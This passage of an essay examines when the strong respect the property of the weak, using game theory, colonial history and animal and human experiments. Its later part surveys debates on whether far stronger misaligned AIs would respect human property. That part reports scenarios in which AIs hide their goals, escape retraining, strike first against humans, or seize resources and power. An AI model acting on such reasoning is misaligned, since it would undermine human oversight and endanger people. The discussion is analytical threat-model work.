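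Eriksson replies that this leaves out an alternative. People could share with those who are temporarily inactive and exclude only those who will never be active. The same goods would then go to fewer people. Severe and permanent disabilities are usually easy to recognise, so people would rarely have to choose between helping everyone who is inactive and helping no one.

A version of Sugden's Mutual Aid Game illustrates the difference. Ten workers agree to help whoever falls sick. In each period one of them, chosen at random, is sick. Each of the others can help him, except for one worker who is permanently unable to help anyone. Giving help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the sick worker's by 3. The table shows average payoffs per period.

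| Rule | Worker who can contribute | Worker who never can |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody helps** | 0 | 0 |
| **Help everyone who is sick** | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| **Help only workers who can contribute** | 1.6 | 0 |

Helping everyone is much better for contributors than having no scheme, but excluding the tenth worker is slightly better still. Either rule could last. Suppose the group helps everyone, except that a member who refuses to contribute gets no help until he has made another required contribution. A worker who refuses to help the tenth man saves 1. But he then has one chance in ten of falling sick in the next period and losing help worth 24, an expected loss of 2.4 if the scheme continues. So no worker gains by refusing alone, though the contributors would all gain a little if they changed the rule together.

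Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf has not shown why self-interested people would choose the inclusive rule. With suitable punishments, repeated games can sustain almost any behaviour, including the exclusion of the weak. Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints that critics often treat as one: that mutual advantage cannot protect the weak, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf answers the first complaint with his model. Van Schoelandt concedes that no such theory can guarantee protection, and thinks the likelihood of protection needs further research.

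Sugden gives a more plausible account of how the weak might come to be included. He denies that the relationship is mutually advantageous, since nobody would make a private agreement to exchange help with someone who can give none. But people stretch rules beyond the cases that produced them. Workers who are used to the rule "everyone who is well should contribute" can easily come to think "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". They may also think it cruel to deny a fellow worker help because of something he cannot change. Once everyone expects the inclusive rule, following it is in each contributor's interest.

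None of this restrains someone who never needs help. A worker who could not fall sick would pay into the scheme and get nothing back, and losing his good standing would not hurt him. In Vanderschraaf's game, a person who was always a provider could lose only when active recipients destroyed what he had made. If they could not do that either, he could keep everything, so third parties can protect the weak only from people they can hurt.

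### Buying land from people who could fight

Colonial history offers a rough test of Hume's condition, because the balance of power between settlers and existing owners changed over time. If owners are secure only while they can resist, settlers should have respected their land rights at first and stopped doing so as the owners grew weaker. The American legal historian Stuart Banner described much the same pattern in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005).

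English settlers in seventeenth-century North America often bought land from Indians. The settlers were few, they wanted trade and allies, and buying was usually cheaper and safer than fighting. Many sales were fraudulent or made by people with no authority to sell, but even then the buyers were treating the land as somebody's property. Hume's claim that Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice was therefore too sweeping. When he published it in 1751, British colonies were still negotiating with powerful peoples such as the Iroquois.

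Purchase protected weaker peoples less well. In 1737 the Penn family, who owned the colony of Pennsylvania, relied on an old deed that supposedly gave them as much Lenape land as a man could walk in a day and a half. They hired fast runners and had a path cleared in advance. When the Lenape protested, the Iroquois took the colony's side and ordered them to leave. Vanderschraaf's model depends on third parties who punish exploitation, but here the strongest third party had more to gain by siding with the exploiter.

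After independence, the United States told Indian nations that it had won their land by defeating Britain. Many resisted, and by the end of the 1780s the government had gone back to buying, partly because it could not afford the wars. As Indian power declined in the nineteenth century, purchase became more of a formality. The Supreme Court held in 1823 that Indians had only a right to occupy their land, and could not sell it to private buyers. In 1835 American officials bought the Cherokee homeland through a treaty signed by a small faction, against the wishes of the Cherokee government. Three years later, soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west.

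The United States went on making treaties with Indian nations until 1871, even though it could often have taken the land without them. Hume's condition does not explain why a powerful government kept up the form of purchase for so long. Habit, a wish to appear lawful, and the scruples of some officials probably contributed. But this did little to help sellers who could no longer refuse.

New Zealand and Australia make a sharper contrast, because the same empire colonised both. In 1840 perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand. Many Māori had guns and experience of war. In the Treaty of Waitangi that year, the British Crown promised to protect Māori possession of their land and claimed the sole right to buy it. By about 1860 Europeans were the majority. War broke out in 1860 over a disputed purchase, and an Act of 1863 allowed the government to confiscate the land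 of tribes it considered rebels. From 1865 a new court converted shared customary ownership into individual titles, which settlers could buy more easily.

From 1788 onwards, the British generally took land in Australia without buying it. When the settler John Batman made his own agreement with Aboriginal leaders near present-day Melbourne in 1835, the governor declared it void because the land belonged to the Crown. Aboriginal people fought settlers in many places and killed some of them, so they were not incapable of all resistance, but the British did not consider the harm great enough to negotiate. Hume's condition is therefore a poor guide to what colonists did.

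The colonies also differed in ways other than power. Banner, who compared them in *Possessing the Pacific* (2007), emphasised that the British saw Māori as farmers and Aboriginal people as wanderers who did not cultivate the soil. British attitudes had also changed by 1840, after missionaries and opponents of slavery campaigned for better treatment of colonised peoples. The Cherokee case suggests that farming was not enough to protect a people's land. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and still lost their land once they could not defend it.

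Both countries later reopened the question. In 1975 New Zealand set up a tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1992 the High Court of Australia rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody before the British came, and recognised native title where it had survived. The original owners had not regained the military power to force these changes. The changes fit better with Hume's account of moral approval, in which people condemn thefts that do not harm them, though in Australia that disapproval took two centuries to change the law.

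## Models and experiments on unequal strength, 1976–2026

Hume did not say how strongly the weak must be able to resist before the strong have reason to respect their property. Maynard Smith and Parker's work on contests between unequal fighters makes it possible to calculate a limit.

### Common sense and paradox

Suppose a large animal and a small one want the same thing, and both can see which is larger. The larger would win a fight with probability x, which is more than one half. If an injury would do more harm than the prize would do good, it is always stable for the larger animal to fight and the smaller to retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker called this the "common-sense" strategy. Sometimes it is also stable for the smaller animal to fight and the larger to retreat. They called this "paradoxical", a word also used for the anti-bourgeois strategy, where it refers to ownership rather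 than strength.

The paradoxical rule can last because the larger animal expects the smaller one to fight. With the usual payoffs of 4 for the prize and −10 for an injury, a larger animal that wins 60% of its fights averages 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6 from attacking and 0 from leaving, so it leaves. If it wins 80% of its fights, it averages 1.2 from attacking, and the rule can no longer last.

Respect for ownership has the same limit. When an owner is smaller than the intruder, the bourgeois rule requires the stronger animal to retreat from the weaker one. The rule can do this only where the paradoxical rule would also be stable.

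Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that paradoxical rules occur in nature. Injuries would have to be serious, and size would have to be easy to judge but a poor guide to who wins. In their model of mistakes about size, each animal judges correctly two-thirds of the time whether its opponent is larger, smaller or the same size. The paradoxical rule is never stable if larger animals always win fights, but if they win two-thirds of them, it is stable when the harm from an injury is between about 2 and 18 times the value of the prize. A rule based on ownership avoids part of this difficulty, since an intruder can often see who holds a thing more easily than who would win a fight over it.

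When animals cannot see who is stronger, they may have to fight to find out. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads for a prize worth 10, where losing successive rounds lowers a ram's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. If the stronger ram wins at least 95% of rounds, the loser of the first round should leave. If it wins only 70% to 80%, each ram should be prepared to fight up to three rounds. Evenly matched rams go furthest, with 72% prepared to fight a fourth round.

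When a strange ram joins a group of Dall sheep, his rank depends partly on the size of his horns, and only rams of about the same size fight. Settling contests by size rewards bluff, such as a mane that makes an animal look bigger than it is. But opponents then benefit from telling real size from apparent size, which limits how far bluffing can go.

### How strong is too strong?

Let q be the chance that an intruder wins if he fights an owner who resists. Winning gives him V, losing costs him C, and leaving gives him nothing. He has reason to respect the owner's possession only if

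qV < (1 − q)C,

which is the same as

q < C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the limit is 10/14, or about 0.71. An intruder who would win 70% of the time leaves the owner alone, but one who would win 75% attacks. The owner then expects 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 10 = −6.5 from resisting, so he gives the thing up without a fight.

An owner can therefore be safe without being likely to win, as long as attacking him is a bad bet. He is safer when the property is worth less. With C still at 10, an intruder needs a 91% chance of winning before he will fight for something worth 1, but only 56% for something worth 8.

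The limit also depends on how badly a defeat would hurt the intruder. If losing would do only 1 unit of harm, an intruder should fight for a prize worth 4 units whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. A strong intruder may both win more often and suffer less when it loses. Grafen's desperados also have little to lose, in their case because they are already so badly off.

If q is 1, the intruder is certain to win and the cost of losing no longer matters. Any restraint must then have another source. Let S be the loss that follows from taking the thing, such as lost trade or punishment by other people. Taking it is now worth V − S, so the intruder holds back if

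q(V − S) < (1 − q)C.

When q is 1, this requires S to be greater than V. The table shows how large S must be at other levels of strength, again with V = 4 and C = 10.

| Intruder's chance of winning | Expected payoff from fighting if S = 0 | S must be greater than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | No S needed |
| 70% | −0.2 | No S needed |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real conflict. They show two kinds of restraint that look the same to an observer. An intruder who wins half his fights holds back because the owner would resist, and he may stop holding back if he grows stronger. An intruder who is certain to win holds back only because of S, so the owner's willingness to fight makes no difference. For simplicity, the model assumes that winners are unhurt. If an owner who was certain to lose could still injure the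 intruder, that injury would also restrain the intruder, but only if the harm outweighed the value of the property.

Trade can make S large. Suppose a newcomer gains 0.5 a year from trading with the owners, and the trade has a 90% chance each year of continuing for another. If the newcomer took something worth 4, it would lose future trade worth 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5, so it does better not to take it. If the chance is only 80%, the future trade is worth 2, which is too little to protect the owners. Trade also fails to protect them if the newcomer can seize the goods it used to buy.

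Vanderschraaf relied on punishment by third parties, which adds to S only if those third parties can hurt the newcomer. A newcomer's own scruples would also count towards S in the model, and could restrain it even if nobody could hurt it, but the model does not explain why a newcomer would have scruples.

### Monkeys, apes and children

To find out why the strong hold back, researchers can observe what they do when owners cannot resist. Studies of primates come close to this, with rank standing in for strength. Brosnan (2011), in *Property in non-human primates*, reviews two of the best known. In 1985 Sigg and Falett found that hamadryas baboons respected one another's possession of food. An animal only had to be near the food, and others sometimes respected a claim from memory. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, add that dominant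 males respected the possession of lower-ranking males, but that this did not extend to pairs involving females.

In the other study, published in 1991, Hans Kummer and Marina Cords tested long-tailed macaques. High-ranking monkeys usually left a container of food with a lower-ranking monkey that could carry it away. If the experimenters tethered the container to the floor, or attached a long string that trailed out of the possessor's reach, the higher-ranking monkey usually took control of it. Possessors therefore seem to have needed to be able to escape with the container as well as hold it. That ability would make an attempt to take the container less likely to succeed, which in the model lowers q without making the owner any better at fighting.

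Other monkeys may also have protected possessors. Older macaques were challenged more often, and Kummer and Cords suggested that this was because they were less likely to scream and attract help. Brosnan describes clearer third-party punishment in ravens, which attack a bird that steals from another. Dominant animals may also leave subordinates' food alone to keep them as grooming or mating partners. Both are examples of S. But a low-ranking chimpanzee sometimes keeps a carcass apparently because it is so determined to hold on to it, which is an example of resistance by the owner.

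Kanngiesser and colleagues tried to remove the owner's resistance. They formed 14 pairs of bonobos or chimpanzees, each from the same social group, and put the two apes in each pair in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape worked for two pieces of food, wrapped in paper of its own colour, by pushing them along clear tubes until they dropped onto trays. Either ape could then pull the trays to its own side. In the main test, one ape had 45 seconds to do so while its partner could neither reach the food nor attack.

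Chimpanzees with this head start took all four pieces in 95% of trials, and bonobos in 85%. Keepers had identified the higher-ranking ape in each pair, but an ape's rank had no detectable effect on how much of its own food it got. Apes therefore did not seem to respect a higher-ranking partner's food more than a lower-ranking partner's when the partner could not enforce its claim.

Four-year-old children given a similar apparatus and gummy bears behaved very differently. A child with the head start took everything in only 4% of trials. Across both conditions, children took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and handed it back in 18 of those. Their remarks about the sweets were mostly about who owned them and hardly ever about fairness.

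For 45 seconds, each child had something like complete power over the partner's sweets. However, the children were in the same room, so the partner could watch and protest, whereas the apes were in separate rooms. The children also attended the same kindergarten and would meet again, but this alone cannot explain the difference, because the apes lived with their partners too. The experiment does not show whether the children would have left the sweets alone if they had belonged to a stranger who could never complain. The apes also may not have regarded the wrapped food as belonging to anyone until they had it.

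### When the strong have more to lose

Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq (2024), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, found that making one side stronger could help people avoid conflict, and that the stronger side usually gave way. They recruited 432 people in Bologna to play an extended Hawk-Dove game with eleven levels of aggression. In one version the players were equal. In another, one side was strong and the other weak. For the same pair of choices, strong players earned more than players in the equal version, and weak players earned less. The table shows the payoffs at the extremes.

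| What happens | Equal player | Strong player | Weak player |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are aggressive and the other yields | 76 | 87 | 65 |
| You yield and the other is aggressive | 24 | 35 | 13 |
| Both are as aggressive as possible | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Against an aggressive opponent, a strong player earns 29 points less by fighting than by yielding, while a weak player earns only 9 points less. The weak can therefore hold out for longer, although they earn less than the strong whether they fight or yield.

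Players met repeatedly in groups of four strong and four weak players, with a new partner drawn at random each time. By the end, an estimated 45.8% of meetings reached an equilibrium, compared with 24.2% when the players were equal. The strong side yielded more than the weak side in 96.7% of the groups. The final payoffs were also slightly more even than in the game between equals, because the weak player usually got the larger share.

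Bigoni and colleagues suggest two reasons. A split of 65 to 35 is fairer than one of 87 to 13, so it may have served as a focal point. Strong players could also get 35 by yielding, which gave them more reason to avoid a clash. The experiment does not fully separate the two. It does suggest that reducing the losses from conflict is not enough by itself, because coordination did not improve in a third version where equal players lost less by clashing.

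The result offers limited reassurance to weak owners, because "strength" in this game meant higher earnings, not a better chance of winning a fight, and the players had no possessions to defend. Bigoni and colleagues compare the strong side to an employer facing a strike, who has large profits to lose if production stops. In terms of the threshold, such an employer has a high cost of conflict, unlike a conqueror who can take the factory without interrupting production.

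Adamson and Wilson (2024), in *Territory in the state of nature*, studied a kind of strength closer to conquest, the ability to appropriate resources. They modeled how people choose territories when resources are spread evenly or concentrated, and tested the model in the laboratory. Players mostly behaved as predicted, with two exceptions. When resources were evenly spread, equally strong players chose territories that overlapped less than predicted. When resources were concentrated, weaker players chose territories that lay inside their stronger rivals' to a greater extent than predicted.

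### Taking from someone who can retaliate

In *Deterring Exploitation* (2024, revised 2026), Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira gave one person the power to take another's earnings. At the University of Osaka, 328 students each earned 1,000 yen by counting digits, then played once in pairs. One player, the taker, could take any share of the other's money. The owner could not prevent this, but could destroy any share of her own money before the transfer took effect, which reduced what the taker received.

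In some versions of this game, the taker could give the owner money instead of taking any. In some, the owner could destroy the taker's original 1,000 yen, at no cost to herself, instead of destroying her own money. The averages below count a gift as negative taking.

| Version | Share taken | Taker's final earnings (yen) | Owner's final earnings (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 54% | 1,449 | 458 |
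| **Taker may give** | 61% | 1,388 | 375 |
| **Free retaliation** | 59% | 951 | 406 |
| **Both changes** | 36% | 954 | 630 |

Free retaliation alone made owners much more likely to destroy some of the taker's money. In that version 28 of 41 owners did so, compared with 6 of 43 in the original game, and those 28 destroyed an average of 87% of the taker's money. Yet takers did not take significantly less when retaliation was free, and as a result they lost money, ending with an average of 951 yen after starting with 1,000.

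In that version, S was large enough that the average loss from retaliation exceeded the average gain from taking, but it did not restrain the takers. A penalty can deter someone only if he expects it, and these players met only once, so they could not learn from a bad result. A newcomer that misjudges how much it depends on the owners could make the same mistake.

Average taking fell substantially only when giving was possible and retaliation was free, mainly because more people took nothing. Of the 40 people in the taker's role, 12 gave something, five neither gave nor took, and the 23 who took still took 68% on average. The drop was clear compared with the versions that made only one of the changes, but less certain compared with the original game, where one statistical test met the usual standard and another did not.

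Drouvelis and colleagues argue that taking looks worse when the taker could have been generous, and that takers therefore expected harsher retaliation. The owners' behaviour gives this limited support. After allowing for the amount taken, owners who could retaliate at no cost reduced the taker's earnings by similar amounts whether or not he could have given. Takers may have wrongly expected a difference, but the researchers did not ask them what they expected. The chance to give may also have made some takers less comfortable about taking.

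The taker in this game could always take the money, so his position resembles q = 1. But the owner could still make him worse off afterwards, which neither Hume's defenceless creatures nor the owners in Faillo's experiment could do. The restraint that Faillo found suggests that people sometimes hold back even when S consists only of their own reluctance, but neither experiment suggests that owners should rely on such restraint.

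### The economy of the jungle

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a society with no such restraint in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). Everyone in their model has a known rank in strength. Anyone can take goods from a weaker person without loss, and nobody can form an alliance. An allocation of goods is an equilibrium if no one wants anything that is unclaimed or that a weaker person holds.

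Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Carl. There are three houses, and all three people like the one by the river best, the one on the hill second and the one in the wood least. If Carl lives by the river, a convention of respecting possession lets him stay. In the jungle, Ana takes the river house, Ben takes the hill house and Carl is left with the wood house, regardless of who lived where first.

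The jungle is as peaceful as a society with property. Nobody fights, because everyone knows who would win, just as the smaller animal retreats under the common-sense rule. The jungle can also be efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no other arrangement of the houses would make one person better off without making another worse off. Peace and efficiency are therefore not enough to show that people respect property; one also has to know whether a strong person ever leaves a weaker one with something the strong person wants.

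Piccione and Rubinstein assumed that each person can use only a limited amount, so the strongest leaves something for everyone else. Carl gets the wood house because neither Ana nor Ben wants it. This limit is Carl's only protection, because Ana would take all three houses if she could use them.

The model also assumes that the goods already exist. If the weak have to produce them, the strong may do better by taking less. Suppose a farmer grows 10 sacks of grain a year but gives up farming if he is left with fewer than 5. A stronger neighbour who takes the whole harvest gets 10 sacks once, while one who takes 5 a year has more by the third year. As in Hartley's examples of tribute, the farmer keeps part of what he grows because his work is useful to the neighbour. If the neighbour could grow more on the land without him, the neighbour would do better to take the field.

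## AI systems as much stronger newcomers: the dispute since 2009

Some writers expect future AI systems to resemble the neighbour who could do better on the farmer's land without the farmer. They would be far stronger than present owners, would have had no part in forming the rules of property, and might one day need nothing that people produce. Since 2009, economists, lawyers and AI researchers have argued over whether such systems would still have a reason to leave people's possessions alone.

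The argument mostly concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that people do not share. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It has no moral objection to theft, so it will respect property only if doing so gets it more paper clips.

### Law instead of shared values

The American economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people should care less about whether AIs share their values than about whether both live under the same law. He compared people to a retiree choosing a country to live in, who has few skills to sell and so mainly needs the local people to respect his property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves.

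That condition is important. A retiree abroad is safe partly because the same courts protect him and the locals, who would not want a precedent against him to apply to them. If foreigners come under a separate law, the locals can take his house without putting their own at risk. Hanson's comparison explains why people would want a single law, but it doesn't explain why the stronger side would keep to it.

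In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett expects the first misaligned AIs able to plan and act independently to be too weak to take over the world. He argues that they have reason to hide their goals or try to escape while their owners can delete or retrain them at will. If it could own property and make contracts, a paper-clip maximiser with roughly human abilities would do better to earn money and buy paper clips than to steal, because theft could get it shut down.

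A commenter replied that an AI will look for ways around the law, whatever it forbids. Owning property would get the AI more paper clips, but owning property and secretly releasing a pandemic might get it even more. The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth if the people it dealt with died, but had a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would still end up with 1.2 times what it started with. Barnett answered that people with very different preferences mostly live together in peace, and that the right laws could make trade the better choice for most misaligned AIs. The commenter thought this peace owed a lot to people's wish to fit in, which AIs might not have.

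Barnett's argument relies on people being able to catch and punish an AI that breaks the rules. It is convincing while they can, but it does not cover a newcomer too strong to punish.

### Turning conflict into trade

Barnett had drawn on an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which is about AIs that people can no longer reliably control. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

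| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein think current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, like Hobbes's state of nature, in which both sides attack. AI companies own their systems and may delete or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. A misaligned AI that expects this has reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have reason to shut it down sooner.

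An agreement not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work on its own. Such a right benefits AIs at people's expense, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts, and both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 a successful attack would have brought them.

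The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each side does best to trade if the other trades, and to attack if the other attacks. If lasting trade is worth 5,500 to each side, a side does best to attack first when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one in three. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could serve as a focal point by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

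The figures are only illustrative, but the argument has a weakness. At any moment, an AI should compare what it could seize with the value of the trade still to come. After 10,000 peaceful exchanges, an AI that expected only 1,000 more would gain 3,000 by continuing and 5,000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and write that including it would only raise the number of exchanges needed. That is not always true, because if each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade is worth only 3,000 on average. It would be worth more than 5,000 only if the chance were below 0.06%.

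Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution fails in the long run unless human work stays valuable to AIs. They think human work could stay valuable even if AIs became better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its computers if it had more valuable uses for its own computing power.

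Whether it would do so depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can compensate people with food and energy, which it can spare. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

They also accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human work. An AI might even use its property rights to become that powerful. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves.

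Because the model has humanity as a single player, it does not distinguish people who do useful work from people who only own things. An AI that needs human technicians has a reason to keep them safe and willing to work, but it has much less reason to respect someone's ownership of a farm if it does not need that person's work.

### Restraint without a convention

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how much a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would take if it cared only about its own long-run gain. In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc to make paper clips and can buy it or steal it. It will buy the zinc if people can punish theft severely enough, and if punishing a theft would harm them less than losing the zinc would.

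Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If people cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, the AI takes less so they will stay. If they cannot leave, a patient AI still takes only part of their output, like the neighbour who leaves the farmer enough to go on farming. If the AI has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapted this last idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

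He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is too optimistic, because people's output protects them only while the AI has no cheaper way to get the same goods. An AI that could run the zinc mine better by itself would not need the miners. The AI's patience would not protect them either, since a far-sighted AI has more reason than a short-sighted one to invest in replacing them.

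Even where Thompson's argument works, the AI is collecting tribute rather than respecting property, and people keep less if its calculation changes. A convention would protect everything they own, and that protection would come from what others expect.

### Owners who produce nothing

In *The case for AI property rights*, published at the end of 2025, Guive Assadi argues that AIs could have reason to respect human property even if human work became worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that Barnett co-founded and that sells training environments to AI developers.

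Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing the property would make everyone else wonder who was next, and work and invest less. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain. Industrial output fell by about 80%, though civil war caused some of the fall.

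He describes secure property as a focal point that does not depend on affection, military strength or even trade. AIs that earned wages and owned shares would rely on it as people do. They would leave human owners alone, even those who lived entirely off their investments, because an attack on one group would make every other owner less secure. The argument requires many separate AIs that cannot fully trust one another.

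Unlike such owners, Alaskans work, and Texans or Ohioans could easily imagine themselves in the same position. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* in February 2026, suggested that AIs could take away the property rights of everyone who produced nothing and preserve them for everyone else. Assadi replied that a type of AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete and live off its savings, just as people would. Any AI that expects this has reason to oppose a rule that takes property from those who are no longer useful.

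Filan then asked about AIs so advanced that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thought they might still need weaker AIs, which could refuse to work or destroy the computers they ran on if they feared being next. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' computers. Human conquerors have never been able to replace a population with copies of themselves, so AIs might gain more from conquest than humans have.

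Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reject the whole argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think one AI may dominate all the others, and that even if many AIs needed property rules, they could agree on rules among themselves and leave people out. Nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking his hen's eggs. People did not respect the property of dodos either, or, until fairly recently, that of people from other cultures. Soares and Yudkowsky compare human ownership in a world of superintelligences to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They say the arrangement would not last, but do not claim to know how it would end.

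They add that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, or build a third AI that both sides trusted. The AIs could then check directly whether another AI would steal from them, instead of judging it by how it treated people. Assadi doubts that this would remove the need for trust, because today's AI systems are opaque even to themselves and a jointly built AI could contain a hidden flaw.

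Assadi also thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. People cannot trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas AIs will be able to talk to people. A beach ice cream seller may not understand Amazon's legal structure or software, yet Amazon does not seize his stall. But Amazon is subject to courts and police it does not control, and a much stronger newcomer might not be.

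Filan raised the case of pigs, which cannot understand a contract but clearly do not want to die. Assadi replied that animals do not respect one another's lives, so there is no shared rule for people to break. Filan answered that Assadi's argument required only that the strong fear someone stronger, not that the victims reciprocate, and that people who expect powerful AIs have not generally stopped eating meat. Assadi thought most people had never connected the two, whereas AIs would know from the start that more advanced AIs were coming.

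Human owners also differ from hens because AIs that joined the existing property system would get their shares and land from people, while a farmer does not get his title to land from his hens. A rule that human titles had never been valid would therefore undermine the AIs' own. They could avoid this by accepting all past sales and ending human ownership from a particular date, so their dependence on human titles would complicate a seizure but not prevent it.

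### Where would expropriation stop?

The effects of the first seizure of human property by an AI would depend heavily on what other AIs concluded from it. Lewis noticed that a single precedent can fit several rules, and this one could too.

| Rule that other AIs might infer | Who could be next |
|---|---|
| AIs may take from humans | No AI |
| The useful may take from the useless | Any AI that may become obsolete |
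| The strong may take from the weak | Any AI except the strongest |

Assadi's argument requires AIs to infer the second or third rule, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect something like the first. The line between humans and AIs has several features of a good focal point. It is conspicuous, it has only two sides, and almost everyone knows which side they are on. An AI may stop being useful, but it will not become human, so it could support a rule against human owners without fearing that the rule would later apply to itself.

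American history suggests that expropriation can stay confined to one group for a long time. In the nineteenth century the United States took most of the Indians' remaining land, and white settlers did not lose confidence in their own land titles. Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokee a damaging mistake, because it taught other Indian nations not to trust American promises. Even if he is right, that distrust arose among the groups being dispossessed, while his argument about AIs requires it to arise within the group that benefits.

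The lines between groups can also move. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews, but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. AIs might also divide along other lines, such as the company that made them or the country they worked in. Assadi expects groups containing both humans and AIs to compete with other mixed groups. An AI whose customers and business partners were human would lose a good deal if someone robbed those humans.

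Assadi argues that denying AIs rights would make the line between humans and AIs more prominent by giving all AIs the same grievance. He compares this to slavery, which gave slaves a common enemy and sometimes led to massacres when they revolted. This is one of his better arguments for AI property rights, because it only assumes that such rights would avoid uniting AIs against people, not that they would make people safe.

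The size of the prize matters too. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, their total rises from 1 − *h* to 1. But suppose the seizure also makes property less secure, so that each AI faces an extra chance *r* of losing everything. Their expected total is then 1 − *r*, and the seizure pays only if

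*r* < *h*.

An extra risk *r* of 2% is enough to deter the AIs if people own 1% of all wealth, but it would have to exceed 90% if people own 90%. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine people owning almost everything on Earth, which is the hardest case for Assadi. He expects AIs to end up with most property by earning and investing, which would make the human share less tempting. But even a small share is unsafe if *r* is close to zero, as it might be if AIs could read one another's intentions or all accepted that only humans were at risk.

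Assadi concedes that property rights would not protect people from a single AI that could do everything it needed by itself. Such an AI would have no other AIs' reactions to fear. He puts the chance of an explosive, software-driven acceleration in AI progress at 5–10%, and expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time because the AIs' abilities are so uneven. He noted that the AIs of late 2025 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but could not fully replace junior programmers. If gaps like this close quickly, AIs may need people for less time than he expects.

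Having many AIs creates a different danger. Filan suggested that each might have a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had started. With 100 AIs acting independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one would start. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. His personal estimate, not derived from a model, put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

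Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited the conquerors. He attributes it to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and claims that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. But in the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to leave their land, and most ended up on Flinders Island. In 1846 several of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had made an agreement and kept their part of it. So the British could negotiate with the Tasmanians, but the Tasmanians had no power to make the British keep their promises. Tasmanian Aboriginal people, descended from the survivors, still live in Tasmania.

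### Conventions among language models

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can form conventions with one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model chose a name from a list, and the pair scored points if their choices matched. The models remembered only their own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some populations favoured particular names even when the individual models had shown no preference. When the researchers added a large enough minority of models that always used a different name, the rest of the population switched to that name.

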